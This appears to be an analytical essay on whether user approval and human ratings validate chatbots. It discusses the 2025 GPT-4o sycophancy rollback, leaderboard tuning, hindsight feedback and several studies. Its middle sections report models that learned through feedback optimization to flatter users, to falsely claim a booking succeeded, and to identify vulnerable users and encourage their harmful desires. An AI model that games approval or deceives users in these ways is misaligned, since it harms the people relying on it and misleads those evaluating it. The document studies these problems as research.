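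OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. Only the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible.

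The written explanations helped OpenAI check what people meant. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2019 asking labelers what was wrong with a summary or how to correct it. Rankings alone show where people disagree with the document, but several different changes to it might remove the same disagreement.

Some of the disagreements may not have concerned the document, because the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and the AI model that applied it could have misinterpreted it. The model had also learned from human preference data, which might have made its judgments match participants' more often than the document's wording justified. Participants judged individual answers without considering wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation, so OpenAI had reasons not to adopt every popular change.

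OpenAI also did not show the participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It had reason to think that people could review rules directly, because it had already run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI could have tested whether the revision fixed what the participants had objected to by asking them about the new wording and then having them judge a model trained on it.

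## Whether approval predicts what deployment needs

Hired raters and study participants never have to act on the answers they judge, while a chatbot's own users ask about their own code, health or marriage and live with the consequences. These are the anticipated users NASA wants to validate a product, and they judge it in its intended environment. By these two criteria, a user's thumbs-up seems to be better validation than a contractor's comparison.

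User feedback is also attractive for business reasons. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that it costs developers nothing, could allow continuous training, and could help a model adapt to each person's tastes.

But users have a stake in the answer that contractors lack. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly would usually rather hear that they didn't. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes John Schulman, who worked on the overoptimization study by Gao and colleagues, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Anthropic's early crowdworkers did both, which helped them judge whether a reply met their request but also meant that they were rating replies that could flatter them.

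### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The update included a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

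Some invented scores show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one:

| | Primary signal | Signals that favor agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose one change moves 20% of the total weight from the primary signal to signals that favor agreement. The candid answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change moves another 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tests each change separately would not see the ranking flip.

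Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that proved too easy to overoptimize. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. A thumbs-down is fairly clear because people click it in frustration, but a thumbs-up may reward engagement as much as helpfulness.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns suggested that they liked the new version. None of the expert testers who talk to each new model explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some said that this one felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision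 as "the wrong call".

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

| Check | What OpenAI learned | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals during training | The new model scored well on the combined signals | Verification |
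| Offline evaluations | Results looked good, but none tracked sycophancy | Verification |
| Expert testing | The model felt slightly off | Both |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Validation, with a poor measure |
| First weekend of full use | The model fell short of OpenAI's expectations | Validation |

Expert testing belongs in both categories because the testers know the Model Spec well but also rely on judgment and taste.

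The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the updated GPT-4o violated a written requirement. No launch test covered that requirement, and better verification could have caught the problem. The case is therefore not simply one of a model passing verification and failing validation.

The A/B test is a bigger problem for the idea that user approval is validation. Real users tried the product, and OpenAI could have stopped the launch. But the test measured thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning, so a good result partly showed that training had raised those ratings. Ziegler and colleagues similarly warned about evaluating a model with the same people who trained it.

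OpenAI writes that it also learned from deployment that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in such conversations than in a request to fix a spreadsheet.

OpenAI announced several changes:

- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would treat problems of behavior, such as deception or personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
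- It would give more weight to expert testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would explain updates and their known limitations more openly.

These changes concern testing, launch decisions and communication. OpenAI did not announce that it would stop using thumbs as a reward.

### Training on simulated users

OpenAI withdrew its update within days, so the episode doesn't show what happens when a developer keeps optimizing for users' approval. Williams and colleagues had explored this in 2024 by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from other language models that played the users. After each round, they collected new conversations and ratings and trained again.

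| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or discourage the booking |
| Advice about a risky action | Conversations in which they took the action and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

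The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In these runs, every user gave feedback the model could exploit. That is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, so the researchers repeated that setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. Each conversation included some background on the user, and the model learned to recognize the 2%. It encouraged their harmful desires and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

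Average approval would hide this. Suppose the vulnerable 2% approve of 20% of answers before training and 90% after it, while everyone else's approval stays the same. Overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, so an A/B test would show a small improvement.

Standard tests did little better. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. The researchers then mixed safety data into training, but harmful behavior persisted even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. They also had another AI model filter out harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

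The study used only simulated users, designed to be exploitable. It therefore shows that a model can learn in training to find vulnerable people if they exist and the conversation reveals them, but not how many there are. Contract raters are harder to target because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

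### Advice that people like

Real people tend to approve of flattering advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done, and found that they did so 49% more often than humans on average. The models also endorsed the user in 51% of a set of Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong.

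In three experiments, 2,405 people received advice that either affirmed or disapproved of their side in a conflict. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat with a chatbot. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

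| Sycophantic advice compared with disapproving advice | Imagined conflicts | Own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model that gave them more, and were more willing to use it again. They often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Using these ratings as a reward would train a model to make people less willing to apologize.

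The evidence on conduct is thinner than the evidence on attitudes because most of the measures are stated intentions. The closest to behavior are letters that participants wrote to the other person. In these, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The others had received disapproving advice rather than neutral advice, because people often read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic.

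Participants in the experiments with imagined conflicts had no friendship or reputation at stake, yet they also preferred the affirming reply. Contract raters who are asked to judge from the user's point of view may therefore show much of the same bias.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results. In its experiment, 1,500 people each made 10 decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measure, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after the chat than people who had no chat. Those who chatted also became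 more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to push people further apart.

More sycophancy does not always increase approval. Conlon and Schwardmann also instructed a version of the chatbot to be much more sycophantic, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

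Approval may peak near the amount of affirmation that today's chatbots already provide, which would reconcile the two studies. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred roughly that amount to disapproval, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people preferred it to a much larger amount. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend toward greater sycophancy, which is consistent with such a peak. If approval does peak there, user ratings would keep chatbots from becoming absurdly flattering but would also work against attempts to make them more candid.

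The kind of decision probably matters too. An investor learns something from a biased adviser who still mentions the relevant facts, but someone describing a quarrel gives the chatbot only one side of it, and the reply may contain no facts to correct them.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

More than a year after OpenAI's rollback, sycophancy was still common. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight current models in conversations with a simulated user who pushes for a preferred answer over five messages. Grok 4.6 failed the fewest sycophancy scenarios (26.2%), GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the most (64.4%). About a third of the failures were severe.

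These rates don't measure how often users encounter sycophancy in everyday use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. An AI judge did the scoring, though it agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with one another.

In 94% of cases, the failure the judge cited came after the model's first reply, once the user had begun to insist. A contractor who rates single answers by comparing two opening replies would miss those failures.

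Instructions can reduce sycophancy quickly, but at a price. The researchers also scored whether models acknowledged what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the most:

| System prompt | Sycophancy failures | Failures to respond to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Prioritize accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

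A developer who measured only sycophancy would pick the second prompt and release a model that often ignores the user. The third prompt is a better compromise, but the researchers tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

It is not entirely clear which training stage makes models sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models, from before post-training to release. Dropping an answer, correct or not, because the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Post-training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so this result doesn't show that human comparisons are the only cause.

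Pulipaka and colleagues warn developers not to use their judge as a reward model or to filter training data with it. A model trained that way would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of ten rules, and its score would no longer indicate anything else.

### How a leaderboard became a target

Public votes on Chatbot Arena, which LMArena runs, have already gone through this change. Voters wrote their own prompts, didn't know which two models they were comparing, and followed no developer's instructions. As a check on finished models, their votes were closer to validation than most benchmarks. Then the leaderboard became important enough for companies to tune their models to it.

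*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. An unstated policy let a few companies try many variants and publish only the best score. This can raise a company's published score through luck alone. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. If the variants differ in style, the company can also pick the style voters like most.

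The model listed on the leaderboard could differ from the one available to the public. When Llama 4 Maverick appeared in April 2025, the leaderboard showed an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model Meta released. Votes on that version could not validate the released model.

Companies also received voters' prompts and choices, which they could train on. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of this data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from LMArena's site. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement, since the votes contain information about what people want. But after such training, a high rank is weaker evidence that people will like the model in other settings. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and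 LMArena responded publicly to their criticisms.

The voters did nothing differently when companies began to tune models for their approval. Their votes could validate a model built without reference to the leaderboard, but served as an oracle once developers used them to choose or train the next variant.

### Feedback after the outcome

A thumbs-up usually comes before the user knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting feedback later, or simulating the outcome so that nobody has to wait. In their main example, a chatbot helps a customer choose a product:

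1. A simulated customer asks about features, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and decides whether to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K.
3. The evaluator compares two such interactions knowing how each one ended.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on these comparisons.

A false claim about 8K can still persuade the customer to buy, but it can't change the simulated television. The chatbot gains by raising the customer's hopes when feedback is immediate, but under hindsight feedback those hopes lead to a disappointing purchase and a bad rating.

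The researchers trained one model on each kind of feedback and tested both on 200 people. They scored each decision as −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
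|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots scored about equally on satisfaction right after the chat, but customers who used the one trained on immediate approval would have done better on average to buy nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with the quality of customers' decisions only for the hindsight-trained chatbot.

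This is strong evidence, but only about a simple case. The outcome of buying a television is quick and easy to check, and the researchers knew the right answer. They acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation. The training feedback also came from a language model playing the customer. And once developers train on hindsight ratings, a model could learn to exploit those ratings wherever the simulation is predictably wrong.

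Many consequences of chatbot use take weeks to appear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. After each conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling more understood and better helped than the other chatbot users. But over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

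The difference is small and based on self-reports, and people spent no less time with others. But the conversation ratings and the longer-term measure favored different chatbots, and a company that collected only the ratings would not have known about the disagreement.

Long-term measures like this one are unlikely to replace comparisons as a training signal. Detecting a difference of 0.19 points between two chatbots took more than a thousand people and three weeks, and nobody could trace the difference to a particular answer. These measures are better suited to choosing between versions of a finished model. This use also protects them from the optimization pressure that spoiled the thumbs data, as long as developers don't choose among dozens of versions by the same measure.

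### Reviewers who can block a launch

OpenAI's expert testers noticed something in GPT-4o that the A/B test missed, but they could only advise. OpenAI has committed to letting such doubts block a launch, which preference comparisons cannot do.

Lambert notes that slightly odd models are common and that testers can find it hard to say what is wrong with them. Letting testers veto a launch over every uneasy feeling would delay useful updates for no good reason. Lambert also points out that many employees of AI companies use carefully written prompts or special model versions, so they may not see what an average customer sees.

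A more workable rule is to pause the launch until someone has investigated any serious doubt. In April 2025, the testers' complaint about tone could have led OpenAI to look beyond the average thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and read conversations in which users asked for personal advice, where the flattery would have been hard to miss. The testers did not need to diagnose the problem correctly for their complaint to prompt that check.

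### When users and designers disagree

Users seemed to like OpenAI's update, but the company's Model Spec said that models should not behave that way. OpenAI wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". In Coyne's terms, it treated users' ratings as evidence, not authority. If the ratings had carried authority, OpenAI would have had no grounds to withdraw a model that its test users preferred. The users who happen to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also a poor substitute for a representative sample of the public.

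Treating ratings as evidence gives the company a lot of power, because the company decides what the evidence means. How much of that power is justified depends on what the disagreement is about.

Users would often agree with the designers after learning more. The shopper who rated the chatbot highly and then returned the television, for example, has changed their mind. A designer who gives more weight to the later rating is still following the user's expectations.

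When the disagreement is about taste, users have the better claim. They are the authorities on whether a reply feels warm or cold, and a company that trained all warmth out of a model to protect them from flattery would be replacing their preference with its own. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three styles of chatbot, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They may have understood what they were getting, and a small average drop in social satisfaction is more a reason to warn them or offer alternatives than to forbid the sycophantic style.

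User approval is weakest as evidence when someone else is harmed. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the friend or relative who might have received an apology never rated the chatbot. NASA's account of stakeholders includes interested parties besides customers and users, and a rating from one side of a quarrel can't represent the other. The designers can't simply speak for the absent person either, because their company gains when satisfied users come back. They need evidence of the harm and a written rule that outsiders can criticize, and they should be willing to change the rule if the harm turns out not to exist.
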